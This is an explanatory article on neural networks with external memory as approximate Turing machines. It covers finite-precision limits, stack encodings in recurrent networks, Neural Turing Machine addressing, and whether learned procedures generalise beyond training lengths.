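# Neural networks with external memory as approximate Turing machines, and how far their learned behaviour extends beyond training lengths

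## Why would a neural network need external memory to act like a Turing machine?

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of computation that follows a finite table of rules to read, write and move along an unlimited tape of symbols, one cell at a time. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. Researchers have long tried to combine the two by using the network as a controller, which chooses each step, and giving it an external memory that engineers can enlarge without changing the network. The best-known of these memory-augmented networks is the Neural Turing Machine, which Graves, Wayne and Danihelka presented in *Neural Turing Machines* (2014) by analogy with a finite machine that gains an infinite tape. Language models that write notes to a file and read them back have a similar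 structure. Two questions apply to all these systems: which computations they could carry out in principle, and whether a procedure learned on short inputs still works on long ones.

### A machine that copies

Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, modelled his machine on a person calculating on squared paper. The machine has a finite number of conditions, now called states, and scans one square of a tape at a time. The current state and the scanned symbol together determine which symbol the machine writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next.

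Consider a machine that copies a string of 0s and 1s. The tape holds the string, then a separator #, then endless blank squares. The machine starts on the first symbol in the state "pick", and five states are enough:

| State | reads 0 | reads 1 | reads # | reads X | reads blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick | write X, right, carry 0 | write X, right, carry 1 | halt | – | – |
| carry 0 | right | right | right | – | write 0, left, return 0 |
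| carry 1 | right | right | right | – | write 1, left, return 1 |
| return 0 | left | left | left | write 0, right, pick | – |
| return 1 | left | left | left | write 1, right, pick | – |

Where the table gives only a direction, the machine leaves the symbol unchanged and stays in the same state. A dash marks a combination that never arises.

On the string 01, the machine overwrites the 0 with the place-marker X and enters the state "carry 0", which holds the erased bit. It moves right, past the 1 and the separator, to the first blank square and writes 0 there, so the tape reads `X1#0`. It then moves left to the X, restores the 0, steps right and returns to the state "pick". Copying the 0 takes seven moves. The machine copies the 1 in the same way in seven more, and the tape changes from `0X#0` to `0X#01` to `01#01`. The machine is then on the separator, where it halts.

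For a string of n symbols, the same table takes n(2n + 3) moves and fills 2n + 1 squares. A string of 1,000 symbols needs about two million moves and 2,001 squares, but still only five states. The state holds at most one symbol of the string, and the tape holds everything else about the machine's progress, such as which symbol comes next and where the copy ends.

Turing allowed only finitely many states of mind because, he argued, if there were infinitely many, some would be so close together that a person would confuse them. He thought this restriction mattered little, because more complicated states of mind "can be avoided by writing more symbols on the tape". He also imagined a worker who leaves after every step and resumes from a written note, which replaces the state of mind.

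Turing's universal machine also has one fixed table, but it can reproduce the run of any other machine whose description is on its tape. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that for any computable problem, some Turing machine computes it. The thesis is not a theorem, and Turing regarded the arguments for it as appeals to intuition. A class of systems is Turing-complete if, for every computable function, it contains one system that computes that function on inputs of any length.

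Nobody can build an unlimited tape. The entry *Turing Machines* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an idealisation, which ensures that no function counts as uncomputable merely for lack of space. The entry adds that some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. A more modest version is possible in engineering, where someone can add more tape when it runs out without changing the machine's transition table.

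### What a fixed number of bits rules out

A recurrent neural network reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each symbol. Under finite precision, where each number has a fixed number of bits, the hidden state can take only finitely many values. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) gives the count as 2^(kD) for D numbers of k bits each. Each new hidden state depends only on the previous one and the current symbol, so such a network is a finite automaton, a machine with a finite set of states and no other memory.

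A network can also be built to simulate an automaton. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each state of the automaton its own unit, with exactly one unit switched on at a time, and gives each input symbol a matrix of 0s and 1s. Multiplying the hidden state by the symbol's matrix switches on the unit for the next state. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (2023) establishes a similar equivalence for language models built from on-off units.

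Suppose a network with B bits of hidden state must read a whole binary string before it writes the copy. There are 2^n strings of n bits but at most 2^B states, so if n is larger than B, at least two different strings leave the network in the same state. The network then writes the same output for both, and at least one of the copies is wrong. However large B is, the network will copy at least one string of B + 1 bits incorrectly.

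Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) quantify this argument in *Repeat After Me*. They show that the fraction of uniformly random strings a network copies correctly is at most the number of its possible states divided by the number of possible strings. If the strings contain ten more bits than the network's state can hold, it can copy at most one in 1,024 correctly. This bound holds regardless of training or parameter count, because it concerns only the memory that changes with the input.

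The same reasoning applies to comparing two strings. Zubić and colleagues prove that a finite automaton needs at least 2^n states to decide whether two n-bit strings are equal, while a single fixed controller with a tape can do it for every n. Recording which of 2^n states the automaton is in takes only n bits, however. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a hidden state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each can store at least 2,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. A network of ordinary size can therefore hold a fairly long text, but it cannot copy strings of every length.

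External memory can take a network beyond finite automata only if the memory can grow with the computation. Zubić and colleagues consider a tool with M possible memory states that follows finite rules both when it reads the input and when it answers commands. A single larger finite automaton can produce exactly the same output by tracking the network's state and the tool's state together. The tool is therefore equivalent to only about log₂ M extra bits of hidden state.

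This count applies to networks that compress past input into a state of fixed size. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, instead keeps a record for every input symbol and reads from all of them, so its working memory grows with the input.

### A ladder of memory types

Copying requires more than a finite automaton but less than a full Turing machine. The standard way to grade tasks between these extremes is the Chomsky hierarchy, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky's work in the 1950s. In *Three Models for the Description of Language*, he argued that no finite-state process could serve as a grammar of English, and his later work arranged grammars in a series from Turing machines down to finite automata. Every machine in the hierarchy has a finite controller, and the levels differ in the memory attached to it. The examples below largely follow *Neural Networks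 and the Chomsky Hierarchy* by Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), who also trained networks on tasks from several levels.

| Memory besides the state | Machine | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| None | Finite automaton | Check that a string is a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s |
| Stack | Pushdown automaton | Reverse a string |
| Bounded tape | Linear bounded automaton | Copy a string |
| Unlimited tape | Turing machine | Accept the description of any machine that eventually halts |

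A stack gives access only to the most recently added item. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, compare it to a pile of cafeteria trays. If 0 goes in and then 1, they come out as 1 and then 0. This makes it easy to reverse a sequence with a stack, but copying needs the symbols in their original order. A tape can supply them in that order because the controller can return to any square. The copying machine above fills 2n + 1 squares for n symbols, so a tape proportional in length to the input is enough.

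The task in the last row has no such limit. A Turing machine can simulate the machine described on its tape and accept if the simulation halts, but nobody can know beforehand how much tape this will use. If the simulation never halts, the Turing machine never gives an answer. Each level includes the ones below it, since a machine can leave its extra memory unused.

A task's place on the ladder depends on inputs of all lengths taken together. If no string may exceed 100 symbols, a large enough finite automaton, or even a lookup table, can do the copying. A network that scores perfectly on strings of up to 100 symbols may therefore have learned a general copying procedure or one that fails at 101.

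### Representing, learning and staying correct

Length generalisation means staying correct on inputs or runs longer than any met in training. It is easily confused with two weaker properties. A network *can represent* a procedure if some setting of its parameters carries it out, and *can learn* the procedure if training finds a setting that works on inputs like the training examples. That setting may still fail at greater lengths, because many different rules agree on all the short cases. Delétang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which has infinitely many possible continuations. They also note that gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps, cannot search every possible setting, so a design that is Turing-complete in theory may not be universal in practice.

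Copying experiments show that the three properties can occur separately. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and two kinds of network with a fixed-size state, the older LSTM and the newer Mamba, to copy random strings of letters. With strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, and the LSTM did not learn the task. In a separate run, they trained every model on strings of up to 50 letters until all of them were perfect at those lengths, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of the LSTM and Mamba fell to zero almost as soon as the strings grew longer than 50, while that of the transformers declined much more gradually. The fixed-state networks had learned a way of copying that worked only for short strings, and lack of memory can hardly explain a failure so close to the training length, because 60 random letters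 carry fewer than 300 bits.

The transformers had not learned the Turing machine's procedure either. They located their position by searching the input for the last few letters they had written, and Jelassi and colleagues found that copying failed when the input contained long repeated passages. Much larger models have trouble with repetition too. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) describes frontier language models that copy random strings accurately but fail on repetitive ones. Given 300 b's to copy, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters. The five-state machine above copies 300 identical symbols as easily as any other 300. Tests can therefore differ from training in repetition as well as length.

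### The line of reasoning in five premises

One can argue from Turing's result to a hopeful conclusion about AI systems that work for a long time with stored notes or files. The argument needs five premises:

1. A finite controller with unlimited memory suffices for any computation.
2. A neural network of fixed size and finite precision can be that controller.
3. Training can find the right controller.
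4. A controller found on short inputs stays correct on long ones.
5. The same holds for safe behaviour: a system that acts safely on short tasks will go on acting safely on long ones.

Each premise needs its own evidence. Proofs can address whether a finite controller with unlimited memory is enough and whether a network can serve as one, though they are only as relevant as their assumptions about precision and memory. They do not show what training will find. Zubić and colleagues, for example, state that their results concern what a network can express and do not address learnability. Finding out whether training reaches the right controller requires training networks and examining their behaviour. Evidence that a network stays correct on longer inputs must come either from tests, which always stop at some finite length, or from a theorem that links short cases to long ones.

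Delétang and colleagues open their study by stating that "reliable generalization lies at the heart of safe ML and AI", but their tasks, such as copying, have exactly one right output for each input, which a program can check. Whether an AI system acted safely over a long task can be harder to judge, because it may depend on what the system was permitted to do, what information it had at the time and what its actions led to. To show that a system behaves safely, people need a way to judge those things at every length at which they intend to rely on it.

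## Can a recurrent network hold the whole tape in its own activations?

A recurrent network can store an entire Turing machine tape in two of its activations (the numbers its units pass to one another) if those numbers can have as many digits as the computation requires. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved this in the early 1990s, ending a search that began with the first mathematical model of a neural network.

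### From on/off units to a universal network

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of units that are either on or off. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Such units can act as logic gates, so a network with feedback loops can simulate any finite automaton. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) recounts how Kleene and Minsky developed these ideas in 1956 into the basis of modern finite automata theory. But these networks can't do more than a finite automaton, because their on/off units have only finitely many joint states.

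To go further, something in the network had to be unlimited. Some researchers allowed an unlimited number of units. Jordan Pollack kept the number finite in his 1987 dissertation. His "neuring machine" had two kinds of unit, one that applied a threshold and one that passed on its total input unchanged, and some of its connections multiplied activations together. Pollack argued that the machine was Turing universal and conjectured that the multiplications were necessary for this. Siegelmann (1993), in *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, reports that many researchers accepted the conjecture and cited it as a reason to use multiplicative networks in applications.

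*Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) disproved the conjecture with a universal network of fewer than 100,000 units that used only weighted sums. The network was exponentially slower than the machine it simulated because it stored the tape in unary. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) removed this slowdown with a better encoding, using 1,058 units and four network steps for each step of the Turing machine. The journal version, *On the computational power of neural nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1995), reduced the universal network to 886 units and ran the simulation in real time.

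Every unit in these networks follows the same rule:

x_i(t + 1) = clamp( Σ_j a_ij · x_j(t) + Σ_k b_ik · u_k(t) + c_i )

Here the x_j are the activations, the u_k are the input signals, and the a, b and c are fixed weights. The clamp function sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. An activation can therefore be any fraction from 0 to 1, and the network stores the tape in the digits of such fractions.

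### A tape in two numbers

The 1992 construction first splits the tape into two stacks at the machine's head. One stack holds the scanned square and everything to its left, and the other holds everything to its right, each with the symbol nearest the head on top. To move the head one square to the right, the machine pops a symbol from the right-hand stack and pushes it onto the left-hand one. To write, it replaces the top symbol of the left-hand stack.

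Suppose the tape contains only 0s and 1s, and a stack holds the symbols a_1, a_2, …, a_k, counted from the top. Siegelmann and Sontag represent the stack by one number:

q = Σ (2a_i + 1) / 4^i

In base 4, this writes each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The empty stack is q = 0. Each stack operation then takes only simple arithmetic:

- Push b: replace q with q/4 + (2b + 1)/4.
- Read the top symbol: top = clamp(4q − 2).
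- Pop: replace q with 4q − (2·top + 1).
- Test for emptiness: clamp(4q) is 0 for an empty stack and 1 for any other.

Pushing 1, then 0, then 1 onto an empty stack and popping once gives these values:

| Operation | Calculation | q | q in base 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 |
| Push 1 | 0/4 + 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Push 0 | 0.75/4 + 1/4 | 0.4375 | 0.13 |
| Push 1 | 0.4375/4 + 3/4 | 0.859375 | 0.313 |
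| Pop | 4 × 0.859375 − 3 | 0.4375 | 0.13 |

Before the pop, the network reads the top symbol as clamp(4 × 0.859375 − 2) = clamp(1.4375) = 1, so the pop subtracts 3. The result is exactly the value q had before the last push.

Base 4 leaves gaps that make the top symbol easy to read. With a 0 on top, q is at least 0.25 and less than 0.5, and with a 1 on top it is at least 0.75, so one clamped sum can tell the two cases apart. Ordinary binary has no such gap. A stack holding a single 1 would have the value 0.5, and a 0 on top of twenty 1s would be less than a millionth below that. Longer stacks would come closer still, so no fixed number of clamped sums could separate every such pair.

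The network must also choose which operation to apply. An obvious method is to multiply each candidate result by a control signal, which is 1 for the chosen operation and 0 for the others. This would require the products that Pollack thought indispensable. Siegelmann and Sontag use subtraction and the clamp instead. If c is 0 or 1 and q lies between 0 and 1, then clamp(q + c − 1) equals q when c is 1 and 0 when c is 0, exactly as the product c·q would. To pop a non-empty stack when c is 1 and leave it alone when c is 0, the network computes

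clamp(4q − 2·top + 3c − 4) + clamp(q − c)

For q = 0.859375 and c = 1, the first term is 0.4375 and the second is 0, so the stack loses its top symbol. For the same q and c = 0, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.859375, so the stack stays the same.

The rest of the network implements the machine's table of rules in four layers. The first reads the top of each stack and tests whether the stack is empty. The second detects which combination of state and stack readings has occurred. The third computes the next state and four candidate values for each stack (unchanged, 0 pushed, 1 pushed, popped), setting all but the correct candidate to 0. The fourth adds the candidates for each stack and feeds the result back to the first layer. A few extra units load the input into a stack, one bit at a time, and read out the answer.

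The network for a one-tape machine has 12s + 50 units, where s is the number of states in the equivalent two-stack machine. Siegelmann and Sontag estimated that a universal machine needs 84 states, which gives the figure of 1,058 units. For one version of the construction, Siegelmann found that the weights could all be simple fractions, with denominators from 1 to 4 and numerators from −4 to 8.

No program can therefore decide, for every such network, whether a chosen unit will ever take the value 0. Such a program could also be used to decide whether any given Turing machine ever stops, which is the halting problem, and no Turing machine can solve that. For a network of on/off units, the question is decidable because the network has only finitely many states to check.

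### What the digits cost

Each symbol on the stack takes one base-4 digit, or two bits, so a stack of k symbols needs 2k bits. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has a 24-bit significand, the part that holds its significant digits, so it can store about 12 symbols. A 64-bit number has 53 significant bits and can store about 26. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) gives a slightly higher figure of roughly 15 zeros for 32-bit numbers, but some of the 32 bits record only the sign and scale.

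This quickly becomes impractical for the five-state copying machine described earlier, whose tape uses five symbols, counting the blank. In *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, Chung and Siegelmann (2021) extend the encoding to larger alphabets by using a base twice the number of symbols. Five symbols therefore require base 10, or about 3.3 bits per square. When the machine copies 1,000 symbols and its head reaches the last of the 2,001 squares, the left-hand stack contains the whole tape, so a single activation must hold more than 6,600 bits.

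Small errors are as damaging as a shortage of digits, because every pop multiplies them by four. Suppose q is too large by 0.001 after the three pushes in the example. Three pops increase the error to 0.004, then 0.016, then 0.064. The network still reads all three symbols correctly, but the emptiness test returns 0.256 when it should return 0. In a taller stack, the error would keep growing and corrupt the symbols further down. The deepest symbols are the easiest to corrupt because they contribute least to q. The twentieth symbol from the top adds less than three trillionths, so an error of that size is enough to change it.

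*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) implements the construction in code that calculates the weights from a machine's description, without training. One version completes each machine step in a single network step, but it uses base 40, so each pop multiplies the rounding error by 40. Bates calculates that even with 64-bit numbers, this version can make only nine reliable pops, enough to check whether a string of eight brackets is balanced.

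Siegelmann describes these networks as robust in a weak sense, because over any finite period, small enough changes to the weights or the updates don't affect the computation. How small the changes must be depends on the length of the period, so with any fixed level of error above zero, a network may work correctly on short runs and fail on longer ones.

### Integer, rational and real weights

Siegelmann also worked out how what these networks can compute depends on the kind of number allowed as a weight. The table lists the yes-or-no questions about strings that each kind of network can answer, with unlimited time and with time that grows only polynomially with input length.

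| Weights | Unlimited time | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Integers | Those a finite automaton can answer | The same |
| Rational numbers | Those a Turing machine can answer | Those a Turing machine can answer in polynomial time (the class P) |
| Real numbers | All of them | Those that circuits of polynomial size can answer, with a separate circuit for each input length (the class P/poly) |

If every weight is an integer and every activation starts at 0, each sum is an integer, and the clamp turns it into 0 or 1. Each unit is therefore either on or off, like those of McCulloch and Pitts. Rational weights make the stack encoding possible, so the network can simulate a Turing machine.

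Real weights add a different kind of power. A real number can have infinitely many digits with no pattern, so a single weight could encode the right answer for every possible input, including every case of the halting problem. The network would only have to look up the answer, although this can take exponential time. Nobody could build such a network to solve the halting problem, because they would already need to know the answers to set the weight. Siegelmann offers real-valued networks as a model of analog computation, but concedes that their infinite precision may make them irrelevant to how the brain produces symbolic behaviour, because researchers often consider neurons to be low-precision.

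The rational case is the relevant one for comparison with Turing machines, and it also depends on precision. The weights are fixed, short fractions, but the activations need more digits as the tape fills up. If every activation is limited to a fixed number of bits, the network is a finite automaton.

### What a practical recurrent network can still do

Weiss and colleagues studied what recurrent networks can still compute under the conditions in which people normally use them. They assumed finite precision and allowed the network one update for each input symbol, whereas Siegelmann and Sontag let theirs keep computing for as long as necessary after the input ended. Weiss and colleagues found that only some designs can count with these limits.

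The LSTM can count because of the way it updates its memory cell c:

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · c̃_t

The gates f and i lie between 0 and 1, and c̃ is a proposed change between −1 and 1. With both gates fully open, the cell can add or subtract 1 at each step, so it can work as a counter. The GRU, a simpler gated design that many people treat as almost equivalent, takes a weighted average of its old value and the proposed one. That average always stays between −1 and 1, so the GRU can't keep a growing count this way. The basic recurrent network has the same limit because its tanh function keeps each activation in that range.

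A counter with a fixed number of bits eventually runs out, so the finite-automaton limit still holds for the LSTM, although Weiss and colleagues describe its counting as unbounded. The counter runs out much later than a stack does, because counting to n takes only about log₂ n bits. A 32-bit floating-point number can store every count up to 16,777,216 exactly, but used as a stack it is full after about 12 symbols.

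Counting is enough for some tasks that no finite automaton can do. To recognise a run of a's followed by equally many b's, a machine can add 1 for every a, subtract 1 for every b, and check that the count ends at 0. Two counters can recognise equal runs of a's, b's and c's, which a machine with a single stack cannot. But counters cannot recognise palindromes or check nested brackets of two or more kinds. Merrill explains that the number of configurations a set of counters can reach grows only polynomially with the length of the input, while the number of bracket sequences to remember grows exponentially. For the same reason, counters cannot store a sequence in order to copy it.

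To see whether recurrent networks would learn to count, Weiss and colleagues also trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten dimensions, to recognise strings of a's followed by equally many b's. The training strings had up to 100 of each letter. The LSTM remained accurate up to 256 of each, beyond which it began to reject correct strings and accept strings with one b too many. The GRU made errors within the training range, accepting strings with one extra b once there were more than 38 a's. On 1,000 random test strings with runs of up to about 200, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87%.

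Plots of the LSTM's memory cells showed that it used particular dimensions to count. The count was slightly inexact because the gates never opened fully. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that rises by 0.99 for each a but falls by only 0.98 for each b, which would put the count off by one after 100 pairs. The LSTM had learned the right method, which worked on strings more than twice as long as any in training, but the small error at each step limited how far it could generalise.

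### Moving the tape out of the network

Chung and Siegelmann aim for full Turing-completeness without unlimited precision. They list three ways to store an unbounded tape: in activations with unbounded precision, in an unbounded number of units inside the network, or in a separate memory that grows. They choose the third, attaching a network of constant size to two growing stacks of fixed-precision neurons, one for each side of the tape.

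Each neuron in a stack holds a block of p symbols, where p is a fixed number of at least 2. The network itself keeps the 1 to p symbols closest to the head on each side of the tape. If a side already has p symbols and needs room for another, the network pushes the full block onto the stack as a new neuron. If a side runs out of symbols, the network pops the top neuron. A "guard" unit for each side records how many symbols the network holds, and so signals when to push or pop.

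In one of Chung and Siegelmann's examples, the alphabet is 1, 3, 5 and 7, p is 3, and the left side of the tape holds 3, 5, 7, 3, 5, 5, 3, 7 from the head outwards. The network itself keeps the first two symbols, 3 and 5, encoded in base 8 as 3/8 + 5/64. The other six are in two stacked neurons, with 7, 3, 5 in the upper one and 5, 3, 7 in the lower. If the tape grows, the stack gains neurons, but no neuron ever holds more than three base-8 digits.

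This arrangement also limits the build-up of errors. In the original construction, every push or pop rescales the number that represents the entire stack. Here the network updates only the symbols near the head and leaves the stored neurons unchanged. The k-th neuron from the top cannot change until the Turing machine has taken at least k·p steps.

With this memory, Chung and Siegelmann prove that 54 units are enough to simulate a universal machine, with three network steps for each machine step. Their version with unbounded precision needs 40 units. Both networks are small because they simulate a very compact universal machine, which can take on the order of T^6 steps to carry out a computation of T steps. If the memory cannot grow, a finite-precision network can simulate only Turing machines whose tape has a fixed maximum size, and a longer tape requires a larger network.

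The 54 units and their weights stay the same however long the tape is. They form a controller, and the growing stacks are its external memory. At finite precision, then, a recurrent network cannot hold an unlimited tape in its own activations, but it can operate one stored outside the network. This supports the second premise of the earlier argument, that a neural network of fixed size and finite precision can be the controller, provided its memory can keep growing.

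In all of these universality proofs, mathematicians worked out the weights by hand or by formula instead of training the network. Weiss and colleagues thought ordinary training was unlikely to find such carefully arranged solutions. They did train networks to count, but a counter is much more limited than a Turing machine's tape. Chung and Siegelmann leave training to future work and note that gradient descent cannot train their network's memory directly. Gradient descent works only if small changes in the weights produce small changes in the result, but their network either pushes a neuron onto the stack or does not. They suggest making the operations continuous, as several designers of trainable stacks had already done, or using a learning rule that can handle all-or-nothing actions.

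## How does a Neural Turing Machine read and write its memory?

A Neural Turing Machine reads and writes every row of its memory at every step, in proportions its controller sets. Usually one row gets by far the largest proportion, so this can come close to a Turing machine reading and writing a single square. Because the proportions vary smoothly, gradient descent can train the whole system, which it can't do with Chung and Siegelmann's all-or-nothing stacks.

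The controller is an ordinary neural network that takes an input and produces an output at each step. The memory is a grid of numbers with N rows. Graves and colleagues used 128 rows of 20 numbers each in their experiments. The controller works on this grid through read heads and write heads, which are groups of extra outputs named after the head of a Turing machine. A read head returns a read vector of 20 numbers, which the controller receives with the next input. A write head changes the numbers in the rows.

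### Why every row takes part

A Neural Turing Machine reads and writes everywhere in its memory, "just to different extents", as Olah and Carter put it in a tutorial on attention in neural networks. This allows gradient descent to learn where to read and write. If the controller instead named a single row, such as row 5, a small change to one of its parameters would usually leave the address at 5 and the error unchanged. At some point the address would jump to 6, and the error would jump with it. Gradient descent would therefore have almost no information about how to improve the address.

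Each head therefore has a weighting w, a list of N numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. A Turing machine's head corresponds to a weighting with 1 on the scanned square and 0 everywhere else. The read vector is the weighted average of the rows:

r_t = Σ_i w_t(i) · M_t(i)

Here M_t(i) is the content of row i at step t. If the weight on a row rises slightly, the read vector moves slightly towards that row's content, so the gradient shows whether more weight there would have reduced the error. Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, instead kept the tapes discrete and trained the controller from rewards, by reinforcement learning.

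### Erasing and adding

Writing takes two operations, which Graves and colleagues modelled on the gates of the LSTM. The write head produces an erase vector e, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector a. Each row first loses part of its old content and then gains part of the new:

erase: M̃_t(i) = M_(t−1)(i) · (1 − w_t(i) · e_t)

add: M_t(i) = M̃_t(i) + w_t(i) · a_t

The multiplication works entry by entry, so a head can replace some of the numbers in a row and keep the others. An entry goes to 0 only if both the row's weight and the erase value are 1.

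Suppose a memory has four rows of two numbers each, and a head that should act on row 1 puts only 0.8 of its weight there. The erase vector is (1, 1) and the add vector is (1, 0), so a write with all its weight on row 1 would set that row to (1, 0) and leave the other rows unchanged.

| Row | Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 0.8 | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.2) |
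| 2 | 0.1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0.9) |
| 3 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Reading with the same weighting before the write would have returned (0.2, 0.9) instead of (0, 1). Errors this small may do no harm if the controller only has to tell 0s from 1s. The write also changed row 2, whereas a Turing machine alters only the square it is scanning. This damage is more serious because it can build up. One write removed a tenth of the row's second number, and twenty such writes would leave only 12% of it.

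### Finding a row by its content

The weighting itself comes from a sequence of four operations: a search by content, a gate, a shift and a sharpening. For these, each head receives the following numbers from the controller at every step:

| Symbol | Values | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| k (key) | As many numbers as a row has | The pattern to search for |
| β (key strength) | Positive | How strongly the search favours the best match |
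| g (gate) | 0 to 1 | Whether to use the search result or the previous weighting |
| s (shift weighting) | One weight per allowed shift, adding up to 1 | How far to move along the rows |
| γ (sharpening exponent) | 1 or more | How strongly to concentrate the final weighting |

The search compares the key with every row and turns the similarity scores into weights:

w^c(i) = exp(β · K[k, M(i)]) / Σ_j exp(β · K[k, M(j)])

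K is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The softmax takes exponentials and divides them by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. If three rows have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a key strength of 1 gives them weights of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. A key strength of 10 gives the best match a weight of 0.98 and the next best 0.02.

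The softmax also helps training by giving every row a little weight. A small change in a row's score changes the read vector in proportion to the row's current weight. If that weight were exactly 0, the gradient through the score would also be 0, even if the row would have been the better choice.

Searching by content lets the controller retrieve a complete row from an approximate or partial key. But sometimes the controller can't identify the row it needs by its content. Graves and colleagues give the example of a program that multiplies two variables, x and y. The variables can have any values, so the program has to find them by location.

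Copying raises a related problem when a string repeats a symbol. The rows that store the symbol are identical, so a search by content gives them equal weight. The controller could distinguish them by writing a position label into each row, which is why Graves and colleagues acknowledge that content addressing is strictly more general than addressing by location. But the controller would need to produce a new label for each row, including labels beyond any it had used in training. The instruction to move one row forward, by contrast, is the same everywhere in the memory. In experiments, Graves and colleagues found that built-in addressing by location was essential for some forms of generalisation.

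### Moving by location

The gate decides how much of the search result to keep:

w^g_t = g_t · w^c_t + (1 − g_t) · w_(t−1)

At g = 1 the head moves to whatever the search found, and at g = 0 it stays where it was on the previous step. Values in between mix the two.

Next, the shift weighting moves the result along the rows. If the allowed shifts are −1, 0 and 1, it consists of three numbers, and the new weight on each row is

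w̃_t(i) = Σ_j w^g_t(j) · s_t(i − j)

This operation is a circular convolution. It spreads the weight of each row j over its neighbours in the proportions given by s, then adds up the weight that reaches each row i. Row indices are taken modulo N, so the row after the last is the first. If s puts all its weight on a shift of +1, the weighting moves forward by one row.

These operations can work in three combinations. With the gate at 1 and no shift, the head goes directly to the row that matches the key. With the gate at 1 and a shift of +1, it goes to the row after the match, which is useful when the key matches the start of a block of data and the item needed is the one that follows. With the gate at 0 and a shift of +1 at every step, the head moves through the memory one row at a time, regardless of what the rows contain. Consecutive rows are always the same distance apart in this scheme.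 *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine* (2016) relaxes this restriction by giving each row a learned address.

### How a head loses its place

The shift weighting also comes from a softmax, so some weight always goes to the wrong shifts. Graves and colleagues give the example of a head with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on the shifts −1, 0 and 1. Suppose the head starts with all its weight on one row and should stay there. After one step, the correct row has 0.8 of the weight and each neighbour has 0.1. On the next step, the correct row keeps 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and gets back 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 from each neighbour, for a total of 0.66. After twenty steps, the correct row has about 0.2, and the rest has spread over the rows on both sides.

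The last operation is meant to prevent this. Sharpening raises every weight to the power γ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

w_t(i) = w̃_t(i)^γ / Σ_j w̃_t(j)^γ

Sharpening with γ = 2 squares the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, giving 0.01, 0.64 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.66, puts a weight of 0.97 on the correct row. If the head sharpens this way at every step, the blur stops growing, and the weight on the correct row settles at about 0.96.

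A head that moves forward has trouble keeping its weight on the right row if the only allowed shifts are −1, 0 and 1. If it puts 0.8 on +1 and 0.1 on each of the others, all the misplaced weight falls behind the right row and can't catch up, because no shift is larger than +1.

| Steps | Staying still, no sharpening | Staying still, γ = 2 | Moving forward, no sharpening | Moving forward, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
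| 1 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

Sharpening has to be applied early and repeatedly. Without it, a head that should have moved from row 0 to row 20 has an average position of row 14. Sharpening at that point would make things worse, because it favours the rows that already have the most weight, and these are now several rows behind. Even for the head that stays still, sharpening once with γ = 2 after twenty blurred steps would only raise the weight on the correct row from 0.20 to 0.29.

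Sharpening can also fail numerically, because moderately large exponents can turn weights into zeros and lead to a division by zero (Faria and Candido Junior, 2026, *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*). For example, if a head's weight is spread evenly over 128 rows, each row has a weight of 2^−7. An exponent of 22 turns this into 2^−154, which rounds to 0 in standard 32-bit arithmetic. Every weight is then 0, and so is the sum they are divided by. Faria and Candido Junior avoid the problem by doing the calculation with logarithms, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic.

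### A controller with or without its own memory

Graves and colleagues built versions with two kinds of controller, an LSTM and a feedforward network. They compare the LSTM to a computer's processor, with its hidden state as the registers and the memory matrix as the RAM. The feedforward network keeps nothing from one step to the next, so it computes its outputs from its current inputs alone.

Collier and Beel (2018) point out in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* that the system is recurrent even with a feedforward controller, because the memory matrix persists between steps. The controller can write information to a particular row and read it back on the next step, like the person in Turing's account who leaves after every step and resumes from written instructions. Graves and colleagues add that a system with a feedforward controller is often easier to interpret, because more of its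 working is visible in the pattern of reads and writes.

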